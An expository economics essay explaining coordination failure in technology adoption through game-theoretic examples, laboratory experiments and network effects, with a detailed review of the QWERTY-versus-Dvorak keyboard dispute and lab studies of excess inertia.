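# Coordination failure in technology development: why individually promising advances can fail to produce collective gains

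## The games behind coordination failure, with a worked example

A coordination failure happens when people or firms settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached, and none of them can fix it by acting alone. Economists have used the idea to explain recessions, countries that never industrialize, and awkward technical standards that persist after the reasons for them are gone. New technologies are especially prone to it because many are of little use to a lone user. A telephone is useless until somebody else has one. So a technology can attract no users even though everyone would be better off if they all used it instead of its rival.

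Whether that happens depends on the payoffs, and small differences in them change the diagnosis. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, is useful here mostly for keeping track of those differences.

### Two firms and a new technology

Two firms use an old technology that earns each firm 3, whatever the other does. A new technology earns each firm 5 if both adopt it, but a firm that adopts it alone earns nothing. The firms choose at the same time. In each cell of the table, firm 1's payoff comes first.

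| | Firm 2 chooses new | Firm 2 chooses old |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 chooses new | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Firm 1 chooses old | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both firms use the new technology, a firm that switched back alone would drop from 5 to 3, so neither switches back. If both use the old one, a firm that switched alone would drop from 3 to 0, so neither switches. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A coordination game is a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose and there is more than one equilibrium. When both firms stay on the old technology and get 3 each, although both could get 5, the result is a coordination failure in the strict sense, even though neither firm has made a mistake.

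If the other firm moves with probability *p*, the new technology earns 5*p* on average and the old one earns 3, so a firm can expect to gain by moving only if *p* is above 0.6. A manager who thinks the other firm has a 50% chance of moving expects 2.5 from the new technology, and so keeps the old one.

Game theorists call "both choose new" the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives every party a higher payoff than the alternative. They call "old" the risk-dominant choice because it is safer for a firm that is unsure what the other will do. The usual test for risk dominance is which choice is better if the other party decides by coin toss. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) also uses a finer measure, the "basin of attraction" of the risky choice, which is the largest probability of the other party playing safe at which the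 risky choice is still worth making. In this example it is 0.4.

The game is a version of the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives the hare a value of 3, a share of the deer 4 and a failed deer hunt 0, which raises the required confidence to 75 percent. He also quotes Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Adding firms also makes coordination harder. If the new technology pays a firm 5 only when ten others all adopt it, and each decides independently, each of the ten must be just over 95 percent likely to adopt before the firm should take the risk.

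Most technologies can be useful without every firm adopting them. If a firm's payoff from the new technology is 5 times the share of other firms using it, the break-even probability of 0.6 becomes a critical mass of 60 percent. Above that share, adopting is the best choice for everyone else. The remaining firms therefore adopt if the share is slightly above 60 percent, but if it is slightly below, adopters start returning to the old technology, and each departure gives the others more reason to leave.

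People in laboratory experiments do get stuck like this. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, paid volunteers at the University of Manchester to play a game of the same shape, with a safe choice worth 800 points and a risky one worth 1,000 or nothing. Over ten rounds, each against a different opponent, pairs reached the better outcome 2 percent of the time. But the risky choice in that game was worth taking only if a player was at least 80 percent confident that a stranger would take it too, and other experiments have had different results. When Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight experiments with 970 subjects, neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicted by itself what people would do. Where the basin of attraction lay between 0.1 and 0.5, the share taking the risky choice by the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 percent, depending on the experiment.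 People did tend to take the risk more often when the basin was larger. The two firms above, with a basin of 0.4, could plausibly reach either outcome.

Real firms can also watch each other. If firm 1 adopts first and firm 2 can see it, firm 2 compares a payoff of 5 with one of 3 and follows. Firm 1 can predict this, so it adopts, and both firms avoid the trap. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics of standards, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) find this argument fairly convincing for two groups of adopters but much less convincing for many, because the first adopter must then trust a long chain of strangers to reason correctly. A large adopter has a better chance of starting a bandwagon because its move changes everyone else's payoff by more.

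### Changing the payoffs

Many collective losses look like the one above but have a different structure. The next table again has two firms and two options, A and B, but the payoffs are different.

| Game | Both choose A | Firm 1 A, firm 2 B | Firm 1 B, firm 2 A | Both choose B | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (A new, B old) | 5, 5 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | Both A; both B |
| Battle of the sexes | 5, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | Both A; both B |
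| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 3, 3 | Both B |
| Crowding | 5, 5 | 10, 4 | 4, 10 | 2, 2 | Both A |

The battle of the sexes is named for a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see an opera or a prize fight. For firms, A and B are rival standards, and each firm earns more if its own standard wins. Each would still rather adopt the other's standard than end up incompatible. This is also a coordination game, but neither equilibrium is worse for both firms, so the danger is delay or a mismatch. The industry can also settle on the standard that is worth less in total. If firm 1's payoff under standard A rises from 5 to 9, A is worth 12 to the two firms together and B is worth 8, yet "both choose B" remains stable. *Coordination to Technical Standards with Asymmetric Technologies*, part of an online guide to network economics, makes the same point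 in general terms and adds that the firms' payoffs do not include consumers' interests.

The prisoner's dilemma differs from the worked example in one payoff. A firm that stays on the old technology while the other moves now earns 6 instead of 3, perhaps because it copies what the pioneer paid to learn. Staying is then the better choice whatever the other firm does. Skyrms (2007) turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma in the same way, by raising what a defector earns against a cooperator. Both firms stay and earn 3 each, as they did when coordination failed in the worked example, so the outcome alone doesn't show which game they were playing. But if somebody moved both firms to the new technology, they would stay there in the coordination game, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each would switch back at the first opportunity.

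Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with a 60 percent chance of another round each time, and compares always defecting with cooperating until the other side defects. Over the whole run, two cooperators earn 7.5 each on average, and two defectors earn 5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 4. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if the other party is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate too. Firms that deal with each other for years may likewise have reason to cooperate if they trust each other enough, even if they would have none in a single encounter.

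Crowding works in the opposite direction from all of these, since company lowers the payoff. Suppose that two laboratories can each work on problem A, worth 10, or problem B, worth 4, and that two laboratories on the same problem split its value. Both choose A and get 5 each. Neither will switch to B for 4. Together they produce 10, when one on each problem would have produced 14. (This assumes that the second laboratory adds nothing. If the first might fail, some duplication is worth paying for.)

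People often use "coordination failure" for any collective loss from choices made separately. The prisoner's dilemma and crowding are failures only in that loose sense, because they have no better equilibrium for the parties to reach. The same is true of the worked example if firm 2 earns only 2.5 when both firms adopt the new technology. Firm 2 will then never adopt, although the pair would earn 7.5 instead of 6. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish this kind of under-adoption from the chicken-and-egg problem, and the two call for different remedies. Here a small payment is enough, since both firms come out ahead if firm 1 gives firm 2 1 for adopting. In the original game, a subsidy of 1 for adopting still leaves a lone adopter with 1 instead of 3, so "both choose old" remains an equilibrium. A guarantee would work better there, because if someone credibly promises slightly more than 3 to any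 firm left alone on the new technology, both firms adopt and the guarantor never pays. Farrell and Klemperer note that contracts conditional on what others do look promising in theory, but firms seldom use them.

### When talking helps

The firms can sometimes solve this problem by talking to each other. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether to believe a free, non-binding statement of intent. The statement is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, would want to carry it out. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

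In the worked example, "we will move" is self-committing because a firm that expects the other to believe it and move earns 5 by moving and only 3 by staying. A firm that plans to stay also gains nothing by bluffing, since it earns 3 whatever the other does. If a firm that stayed instead earned slightly more than 3 when the other moved, but still less than 5, the statement would remain self-committing, but a firm planning to stay would also want the other to believe it. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a listener learns nothing from such a statement. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of this argument but suspected that talk would still help firms coordinate a good deal.

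Clark and colleagues tested this by having both players complete the sentence "I intend to choose" before each round and showing each the other's answer. In the game where players gained nothing by bluffing, exchanging messages raised the share of pairs reaching the better outcome from 2 percent to 70 percent. In the game where a player who chose the safe option earned 900 if the other took the risk and 700 if not, the share rose only from 5.5 percent to 18.5 percent. The players made much the same promises in both games. When both had promised to take the risk, both did so on 137 of 148 occasions in the first game and 32 of 130 in the second. These results support Aumann fairly well, at least for strangers who meet once.

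Players can also fail to reach the better outcome when they have no reason to lie. In a third game, a player making the safe choice preferred the other to make it too, so neither gained by misstating their plans. About half the announcements were for the safe choice, and most pairs settled on it. The safe outcome paid 900, compared with 1,000 for the better one, and Clark and colleagues suspect the difference was too small to be worth pursuing.

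A promise to adopt the new technology fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma, because each firm wants the other to adopt regardless of its own plans, and neither would follow through. A contract with a penalty can help. If it fines any firm 2 for staying on the old technology, "both choose new" becomes stable, since cheating now earns 4 instead of 6. "Both choose old" is also stable, because each firm earns 1 there and would earn 0 by moving alone. The firms therefore face a coordination game and still need to talk. In the crowding game, announcing "we are working on A" changes nothing, because the other laboratory still earns 5 by joining A and only 4 by working on B. The laboratory left alone on A could pay the other one 2 to work on B, leaving them with 8 and 6, but somebody would have to enforce the deal.

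When two firms back rival standards, each can credibly say it will use its own, so their announcements don't produce agreement. Talks become a contest over who gives up first. Farrell and Klemperer describe models in which the delay uses up much of the gain from agreeing, and they note that the delay can be very long when a committee needs near-unanimity. Firms may not even want to agree. *Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) describes a firm as first deciding whether to fight over the standard or compete within a common one, and that firm's rivals may prefer the other option.

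Coordination failure can be avoided. Devetag (2007), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the laboratory work that followed the discouraging early results and concluded that there are many ways to achieve coordination.

### Network effects, switching costs and history

One source of the payoffs in these games is a network effect, in which a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or something compatible with it. The effect is direct when users deal with one another, as with a telephone or a language. It is indirect when it runs through another product or another side of the market. For example, when more photographers use a film format, more processors handle it, which makes the format more convenient for photographers. Film processing is a complement, a product or service that makes another more valuable.

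Switching costs, such as retraining, new equipment and lost files, are different because they deter even a user who doesn't care what others use. They also make coordination harder. If switching costs each firm in the worked example 1, the confidence it needs rises from 60 to 80 percent. If it costs more than 2, the firms are right to stay, since even a coordinated move would leave them worse off. The survival of an old technology is therefore not evidence of coordination failure until someone has counted the cost of leaving it.

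Network effects are one form of increasing returns to adoption, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Producers' learning is another form, since costs fall as producers gain experience, even if users never interact. Either form can produce path dependence, where the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and tastes. The economist Brian Arthur built the best-known model, in which chance early adoptions determine which technology prevails. The result may be lock-in, where no single party finds it worthwhile to leave the prevailing technology. Puffert, in an encyclopedia article on the subject, lists the three conditions that the economic historian Paul David gave for it: parts that have to fit each other, increasing returns to a common technique, and investments that are hard to reverse.

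Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the most persistent critics of the literature on lock-in, divide cases of path dependence into three degrees, according to whether they involve an avoidable loss. In the first, early events determined which technology won, but no efficiency was lost. In the second, the outcome is worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time, or reaching the alternative would cost more than it would gain. In the third, a better outcome was both known and worth its cost. They doubt that anyone has demonstrated a case of the third degree, because a known, worthwhile improvement is a profit opportunity. The owner of the better technology can sell it below cost to early adopters and earn the money back later. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new, and that defenders of path dependence were never mainly claiming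 market failure. Both points seem fair, and anyone who says that an industry is stuck with the wrong technology still has to meet a demanding standard of proof.

Economists use the term excess inertia when users fail to switch to a better technology even though they would gain together from switching. But users can also move too readily. New users who choose a better technology can strand the installed base, the equipment and users already committed to the old one, and they have little reason to consider that loss. Farrell and Klemperer show that with just two groups, one committed to the old technology and one free to choose, the free group is too ready to adopt the new one.

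### Who has to coordinate

When users choose a standard, there are many small players, often with habits or equipment to protect. They may all stay with the old standard or split between new ones. Farrell and Klemperer cite research on 56-kilobit modems, where two equally good but incompatible standards held back adoption until an international standards body issued a third.

Firms that invest in complementary products are usually few in number, and each waits for the others' products. Development economists made this argument about whole countries in the 1940s. A factory needs customers and suppliers that only other new factories can provide, so industrialization may require a "big push" in many sectors at once. A product that is useful by itself can sell before its complements exist. Video recorders sold before there were films to rent because people could use them to record television,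 while machines that could only play prerecorded material failed partly because they lacked that use. Firms on the same side of such a market still compete with each other, so a film processor benefits from more photographers but is hurt when another processor opens.

Researchers choosing directions face both forces at once. A shared method or dataset becomes more useful as more colleagues adopt it, which is a network effect. Credit for a particular result shrinks as more teams pursue it, but teams still tend to crowd onto one question when a share of the credit for it looks worth more than having any other question to themselves.

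## The QWERTY keyboard: is the standard layout worse than its rivals?

The typewriter keyboard is the usual example of an industry stuck with the wrong technology. The QWERTY layout, named after the first six letters of its top row, dates from the early 1870s, and almost every English-language keyboard still uses it. Its best-known rival is the Dvorak layout, which August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, and W. L. Dealey patented in 1936. They put the most common letters in the middle row, where the fingers rest, and Dvorak claimed that this made typing faster, less tiring and easier to learn. Hardly anyone switched. Whether that was a coordination failure depends on how much better the Dvorak layout is and what it costs to switch, and economists have argued about both since 1985.

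### David's argument

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traces the layout to a mechanical fault in early typewriters. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Striking a key swung a metal arm, the typebar, up against the underside of the paper. Two typebars could jam if the typist struck their keys in quick succession, and the typist couldn't see the damage without lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keyboard, which was originally alphabetical, to reduce the jams. Remington, the arms manufacturer, took on production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

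QWERTY had no commanding lead at the start of the 1880s, when David estimated that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Other firms soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row, where the fingers rest, held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as engineers were removing the original reason for the layout.

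David's explanation begins with touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s. Typists first learned it on Remington's layout. An office gained little from a machine that no available typist could use quickly, and a typist gained little from learning a layout that few offices had. David called this technical interrelatedness. In the terms used earlier, machines and trained typists were complements, and the network effect between them was indirect.

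The system as a whole had economies of scale, because every office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more useful, and every typist who took the training made the machine more attractive to the next office. David imagined typists choosing a layout in random order, with each choice raising the chance that the next typist would choose the same way. Brian Arthur and two colleagues had proved that one option eventually takes the whole market in such a process if the increasing returns are strong enough, though nobody can tell beforehand which one. People who expect QWERTY to win also have a reason to learn it now, which strengthens the effect. A small early lead may therefore have been enough to make QWERTY the standard.

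Training was also hard to reverse, because a touch typist who changed layouts had to unlearn the old one. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, and the cost was falling, so they adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

An employer could have broken the pattern by retraining its own staff. David thought few would, because typists can take a general skill to another employer. That argument is less convincing for Dvorak than for typing in general. As long as other offices used QWERTY, a typist trained on Dvorak would have had few other places to use the skill, so the employer who paid for the training could expect to keep most of the benefit.

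David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His main evidence that the system was wrong came from US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which he said had shown that the higher speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

### The typing trials

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, attacked that evidence and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), their version for general readers, they describe searching several national libraries for the Navy report before finding a copy at Dvorak International, an organization in Vermont. The report had no named authors, but Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself. Dvorak was then a lieutenant commander and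 the Navy's top expert on time and motion studies, and he owned the patent on his keyboard.

The Navy retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak layout for two hours a day. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words a minute, had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent. Nobody knows how the Navy chose the two groups, and it measured their gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one.

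Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain almost in half. Without it, the gain would have been nearly 16 words a minute rather than about 8, compared with 24 for the Dvorak group. That closes about half of the gap between the groups, and correcting the final scores as well would close more. The Dvorak typists also had well above average dexterity despite typing so slowly, so they might have improved quickly on any keyboard.

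Strong ran a better test in the mid-1950s, when the federal government was considering a change to the Dvorak layout. The General Services Administration commissioned him to find out whether the change would pay for itself. Ten government typists trained on the new layout for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days, or more than 100 hours, to regain their old speed. (The Navy typists had needed only 52 hours on average, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, perhaps because they had less speed to regain.) Ten QWERTY typists of similar skill then began a parallel course on their own layout and improved faster than the Dvorak group. Strong concluded that retraining would never repay its cost and recommended more QWERTY training instead. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that Strong's Dvorak typists were less accurate.

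That was the right comparison for an employer whose typists already used QWERTY. It is less informative about beginners, who have nothing to unlearn, and 20 people is a small sample for either purpose. Liebowitz and Margolis also take Strong's results to imply that QWERTY allows a higher final speed. This inference seems weak, because Strong compared typists who were still new to Dvorak with people who had used QWERTY all along.

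Other measurements mostly give the Dvorak layout a small advantage. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, points out that three ergonomic studies in Liebowitz and Margolis's own paper put the advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, simulated a skilled typist's hands on a computer and found an advantage of 5.4 percent, though they also mention another team's calculation of up to 11 percent. In their simulation, Dvorak divided the work more evenly between the hands and kept more of it on the middle row. QWERTY made up some of the difference by making the hands alternate often, which is fast. West, in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards, and they were 4 percent faster with Dvorak.

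Liebowitz and Margolis do not consider gains of this size a clear advantage. Kay replied that small advantages normally decide competition, so a product that is a few percent better ought to win unless something is blocking it. This is a reasonable point, but a typist who already knows QWERTY would also have to learn the new layout.

### When retraining pays

Suppose retraining takes 100 hours, during which the typist does no useful work, and typing is faster by a fraction *g* afterwards. Each hour at the new speed does the work of 1 + *g* hours at the old speed, so the typist makes up the 100 hours after 100/*g* hours of typing. The table assumes 250 working days a year.

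| Gain in speed | Typing needed to recover 100 hours | At 8 hours a day | At 1 hour a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 hours | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| 4% | 2,500 hours | 15 months | 10 years |
| 6% | 1,667 hours | 10 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 75% | 133 hours | 17 working days | about 6 months |

The last row uses the Navy's gain. If training also takes the Navy's 83 hours, typists make up that time in about 14 working days, not far from the ten that David quoted. In Reason, Liebowitz and Margolis asked whether employers with large typing pools would really have turned down a return of 2,200 percent a year, and it is hard to believe that they would have.

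At more realistic gains, whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how much a person types. On these figures, an employer should have been willing to retrain a full-time copy typist for a gain of 4 percent if the typist was likely to stay for a few years. Someone who types for an hour a day would need a decade to break even.

But the table is too favorable to switching. It assumes that the full gain arrives after 100 hours, when typists in the trials were only about back to their old speeds. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6 percent faster after 104 hours, and a group at Oregon State University had reached 97.6 percent of their old speed after 100. The table also leaves out how much the same practice would have raised the typist's QWERTY speed. If it would have raised it by 4 percent, a 4 percent gain from Dvorak is no advantage.

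Beginners have to learn some layout anyway, so for them even a 2 percent advantage would be worth having if the jobs and machines were there. Here David's mechanism could matter. Suppose that a trainee can work only in an office with a matching keyboard, that the chance of finding such a job equals the share of offices that have one, and that Dvorak typists are 5 percent more productive. If *s* is the share of offices with Dvorak keyboards, learning Dvorak is worth 1.05*s* and learning QWERTY is worth 1 − *s*. These are equal when *s* is about 49 percent, barely below the 50 percent that would be needed if the layouts were equally productive. Below that share, each new typist does better to learn QWERTY, even though they would all earn more if every office and every trainee used Dvorak.

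A manufacturer with a clearly better keyboard could have moved typists and businesses to it together, by training typists on it and placing them along with the machines. According to Liebowitz and Margolis's article in Reason, manufacturers ran placement services that supplied businesses with typists as late as 1923, and converting an old typewriter cost only $5 in the 1930s.

### Three degrees of path dependence

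In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence and count only the third as a market failure. In the first degree, an early choice lasts but causes no loss, as when someone parts their hair on the left on a whim and keeps doing so for life. In the second, there is a loss, but nobody could have done better with the knowledge and institutions available. In the third, the loss was known and some feasible arrangement could have avoided it.

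Dvorak's layout did not exist when the industry settled on QWERTY in the 1890s, so failing to choose it was a second-degree error at worst. The Ideal keyboard did exist, but David cited no speed trials for it.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that QWERTY's early rivals competed and lost. In the popular story, a single contest in Cincinnati in July 1888 decided the outcome when Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, won on a Remington. Liebowitz and Margolis searched *The New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many other contests and several other fast typists. In one demonstration, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. A few months earlier, McGurrin had won a five-minute dictation contest at 95.8 words a minute.

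The two tests may not have been comparable, but Osborne's speed still counts against the claim that other keyboards "just couldn't surpass QWERTY". It seems to suggest instead that the layout made little difference to speed. If so, something else must explain why one layout took the whole market. David's mechanism could explain that without implying any great loss.

The later decision was whether to switch once the Dvorak layout was available. To call staying with QWERTY a third-degree error, David needed to show that switching had a known gain larger than its cost. The Navy's finding that retraining paid for itself within ten days would have shown this had it held up, but the later trials provide no evidence to replace it.

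### Is the test too strict?

Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of organizing a change like any other cost. If people stay with an inferior format only because coordinating a switch would be too expensive, then by this accounting the switch is not worth making, and there is no market failure. This can seem to rule out lock-in by definition.

The two firms in the earlier worked example earn 3 each from the old technology and could earn 5 each from the new one, so moving together would gain them 4 in total. If a binding agreement would cost 1 and nobody arranged it, Liebowitz and Margolis would have their third-degree case. If the agreement would cost 5, they would see no failure. A game theorist would call both situations coordination failures, because both firms prefer the other equilibrium. Under the stricter test, someone must also have been able to reach that equilibrium at a cost worth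 paying, which is reasonable to check before recommending a remedy.

Lock-in therefore remains possible under their definition. In their example, it would occur if most buyers of video recorders preferred one format but each was unaware that the others did too. The test becomes circular only when someone infers that an agreement would have been too expensive from the fact that nobody made one, because every surviving technology would then pass.

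*QWERTY in the Long Run* (Langlois, 2009) offers a way around this. Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl had defended David by asking, on Langlois's reading, whether people at the time knew of better keyboards. Langlois objected that the real issue is whether any other institution would have done a better job of choosing the standard. One can investigate that by looking at what other institutions did.

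The federal government employed many typists, bought their machines and would have kept any savings from switching, so it faced few of the coordination problems that David described. Galbraith and Kay report that the Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters after the wartime study, but the Treasury blocked the order. A decade later the government commissioned Strong's test and stayed with QWERTY. Large central buyers can make mistakes too, but the government's choice makes it hard to blame QWERTY's survival on decentralized decisions.

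Private ownership is another possible remedy. Liebowitz and Margolis adapt some payoffs from Arthur to an example in which firms choose between two towns and benefit from each other's presence. If 100 firms were expected, someone who owned all the land in the better town could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting early arrivals. The owner of the worse town could spend only 1,450, so the owner of the better town could outbid them. A patent can give the owner of a technology the same incentive to subsidize its first users.

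The economist Daniel Spulber, who reprinted *The Fable of the Keys* in *Famous Fables of Economics*, makes a similar case about network effects in general. He argues that a small number of users can make contracts with each other, and that when there are too many users to do this, firms that own the technology can coordinate them through prices and contracts.

Dvorak had a patent on his layout and QWERTY had no owner to defend it, so he should have had a good opportunity to promote his keyboard and profit from it. He may have failed because the gain was too small to pay for a campaign. But he may also have lacked the money, and his 1936 patent gave him only 17 years, including a depression and a war, to earn back any subsidy. His failure is evidence against the layout only to the extent that investors could have judged it fairly and financed it.

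### Why Sholes chose this layout

Much of the argument over QWERTY takes for granted that the layout was a poor or arbitrary one. Parkinson (1972), in *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard*, even wrote that Sholes had designed it to slow typists down. The letters that Galbraith and Kay read at the Milwaukee Public Museum contradict this. In 1877 Sholes was worrying that a machine capable of 60 words a minute would manage only 30 if it lost a twelfth of a second on each character. (By his own assumptions it would manage 40, but he clearly cared about speed.)

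Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, explains how the layout could reduce jamming. The typebars hung in a circle, and adjacent bars were the most likely to jam. Numbers and punctuation marks could separate some of the letters, but there were too few to separate them all, so other letters had to hang side by side. Sholes appears to have filled those places with letters that rarely follow one another in English.

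Kay tested this on an 1896 Remington by counting how often letters next to each other in the circle of typebars appear consecutively in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. These risky pairs occur 158 times with QWERTY, or about once every 860 words. They would occur 9,649 times with an alphabetical keyboard, or once every 14 words, and 5,099 times with the Dvorak layout, or once every 27 words.

These large differences make a strong case that QWERTY suited the early Remingtons, but they aren't evidence against the Dvorak layout on the machines its inventors had in mind. From the mid-1890s, manufacturers were introducing typewriters that printed where the typist could see and used a different typebar mechanism. These machines could still jam, but which letters hung next to each other mattered less.

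Kay has drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. In 2011 he considered it strong support for David and Arthur, because a good solution to a temporary problem had outlived the problem. By 2013 he attributed QWERTY's success to technical merit rather than historical accident. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because merit can explain why Remington used the layout in the 1870s, while the habits of trained typists explain why it carried over to machines that no longer needed it.

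Galbraith and Kay go further and see a deliberate business strategy. Sholes's 1878 patent shows the QWERTY keyboard in a drawing, but its claims cover only the mechanism. Galbraith and Kay argue that claiming the layout would have revealed a trade secret, the rule about rare letter pairs. In their account, the drawing was enough to stop anyone else from patenting the layout, and a rival who copied the keys without the matching typebars would still have had jams.

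This is possible, but the evidence for it is mostly a lack of documentation. Among some 600 documents, Galbraith and Kay found only a few minor references to keyboard design, and they quote none that states the rule. Sholes's partner James Densmore wrote in 1872, while getting used to a new arrangement, that "it makes but little or no difference", though he thought it better for all the machines to be alike. He doesn't sound as if he thought the machine's success depended on a secret rule. Sholes wasn't permanently committed to QWERTY either. Smithsonian Magazine notes that he applied for a patent on a different keyboard layout in 1889, although he was working on new kinds of typewriter by then.

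### What the keyboard can still show

Galbraith and Kay deny that QWERTY's survival is a case of path dependence, because they think the layout still works well. They found that QWERTY makes the hands alternate more often than Dvorak does on the most common two- and three-letter sequences, but they counted only 15 sequences. When Norman and Fisher simulated typing a whole passage, Dvorak performed better despite QWERTY's hand alternation.

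Laptops use the QWERTY layout because of typewriter typebars that nobody has used for generations. This is path dependence in the ordinary sense, which need not involve any loss. David later complained in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that critics had misjudged what the idea implies for policy.

Computers have also removed most of the coordination problem. Anyone can change the layout in software without waiting for employers or typing schools, but few people do. The remaining obstacle is the time it takes to retrain, which does not depend on how many other people switch. For someone who already types well on QWERTY and would gain 4 percent at most, staying is usually sensible. Users are locked in, since none finds it worthwhile to switch, but most would gain nothing from switching together either.

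QWERTY may still be worse for people who have not yet learned to type. Dvorak's studies of beginners can't settle this, because they compared children at a University of Chicago laboratory school with pupils at ordinary high schools. The two groups also took different tests and had classes of different lengths. Even so, the Dvorak layout's advantage seemed to shrink as training went on. A fair trial would assign beginners to the two layouts at random and follow them until their speeds stopped rising.

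## Laboratory markets: do people get stuck on the worse technology?

The keyboard dispute has lasted so long partly because nobody has settled how much better the rival layout is. Economists avoid that problem in small laboratory markets by setting the payoffs themselves, so they know which technology is better and by how much. They can then give the worse one a head start and see whether people leave it. Several teams have done this, and differences in the payoffs they set explain why their results appear to conflict. The theory they were testing also shows that people may fail to switch even when they agree on which technology is better.

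### Why firms that want to switch may wait

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of a common standard could trap an industry in an obsolete one. They began with firms that know each other's preferences and decide one after another. If all of these firms want the whole industry to move to a new standard, they all switch, however many there are. As in the earlier two-firm example, the first firm switches because it can predict that the others will follow.

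The result changes if each firm knows only its own preference. In Farrell and Saloner's model, two firms have two periods in which to switch, and switching is irreversible. Both decide at the same time in the first period, and a firm that waits sees what the other did before deciding again. Two thresholds divide firms by how much they gain from the new standard. Firms below the lower threshold never switch, firms above the higher one switch immediately, and firms between the two wait and switch only if the other already has.

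The laboratory version in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Joslin, 2016) uses payoffs that make the thresholds easy to work out. Each firm draws a value *v* between 0 and 10, with every number equally likely, and sees only its own. The table gives each firm's payoff once both have finished deciding.

| | Other firm on new | Other firm on old |
|---|---|---|
| This firm on new | *v* + 2 | *v* |
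| This firm on old | 5 | 7 |

If the other firm has switched, following pays *v* + 2 and staying pays 5, so a firm with a value below the lower threshold of 3 never switches. A firm with a value above 5 would rather both firms switch than both stay. If its value is above 7, it would rather be alone on the new standard than share the old one with the other firm.

The upper threshold, *t*, is the value above which firms lead. A firm that leads is joined by the other unless the other's value is below 3, so it has a 70 percent chance of earning *v* + 2 and a 30 percent chance of earning *v*, for an average of *v* + 1.4. A firm that waits earns *v* + 2 if the other firm leads, which happens with probability (10 − *t*)/10, and 7 if it doesn't. A firm whose value is exactly *t* must be indifferent between leading and waiting, which gives *t*² − 5*t* − 6 = 0. The positive solution is 6, and at that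 value leading and waiting are both worth 7.4.

If one firm's value is 5.5 and the other's is 5.8, moving together would raise their payoffs from 7 each to 7.5 and 7.8. But the first firm expects 6.9 from leading and 7.2 from waiting, and the second expects 7.2 from leading and 7.32 from waiting, so neither moves, even though each would follow the other at once. This is excess inertia, but it is a coordination failure only in the loose sense, because this game has a single equilibrium.

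Excess inertia can also occur when the firms prefer different standards. If their values are 5.9 and 4.5, the second firm slightly prefers the old standard, but the pair would earn 14.4 by switching together and 14 by staying. Neither firm switches first, so both stay. The firms can also make the opposite mistake. If a firm with a value of 6.2 switches first and one with a value of 3.2 reluctantly follows, together they earn 13.4, less than the 14 they would have earned by staying.

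At these payoffs, both firms favor the move but wait for each other in only 1 percent of random pairs. A far more common problem, found in 24 percent of pairs, is that one firm leads and the other never follows. Mutual waiting becomes more frequent when leading is riskier. If a firm alone on the new standard earns only half of *v*, the upper threshold rises from 6 to 7.3 and about 5 percent of pairs wait for each other.

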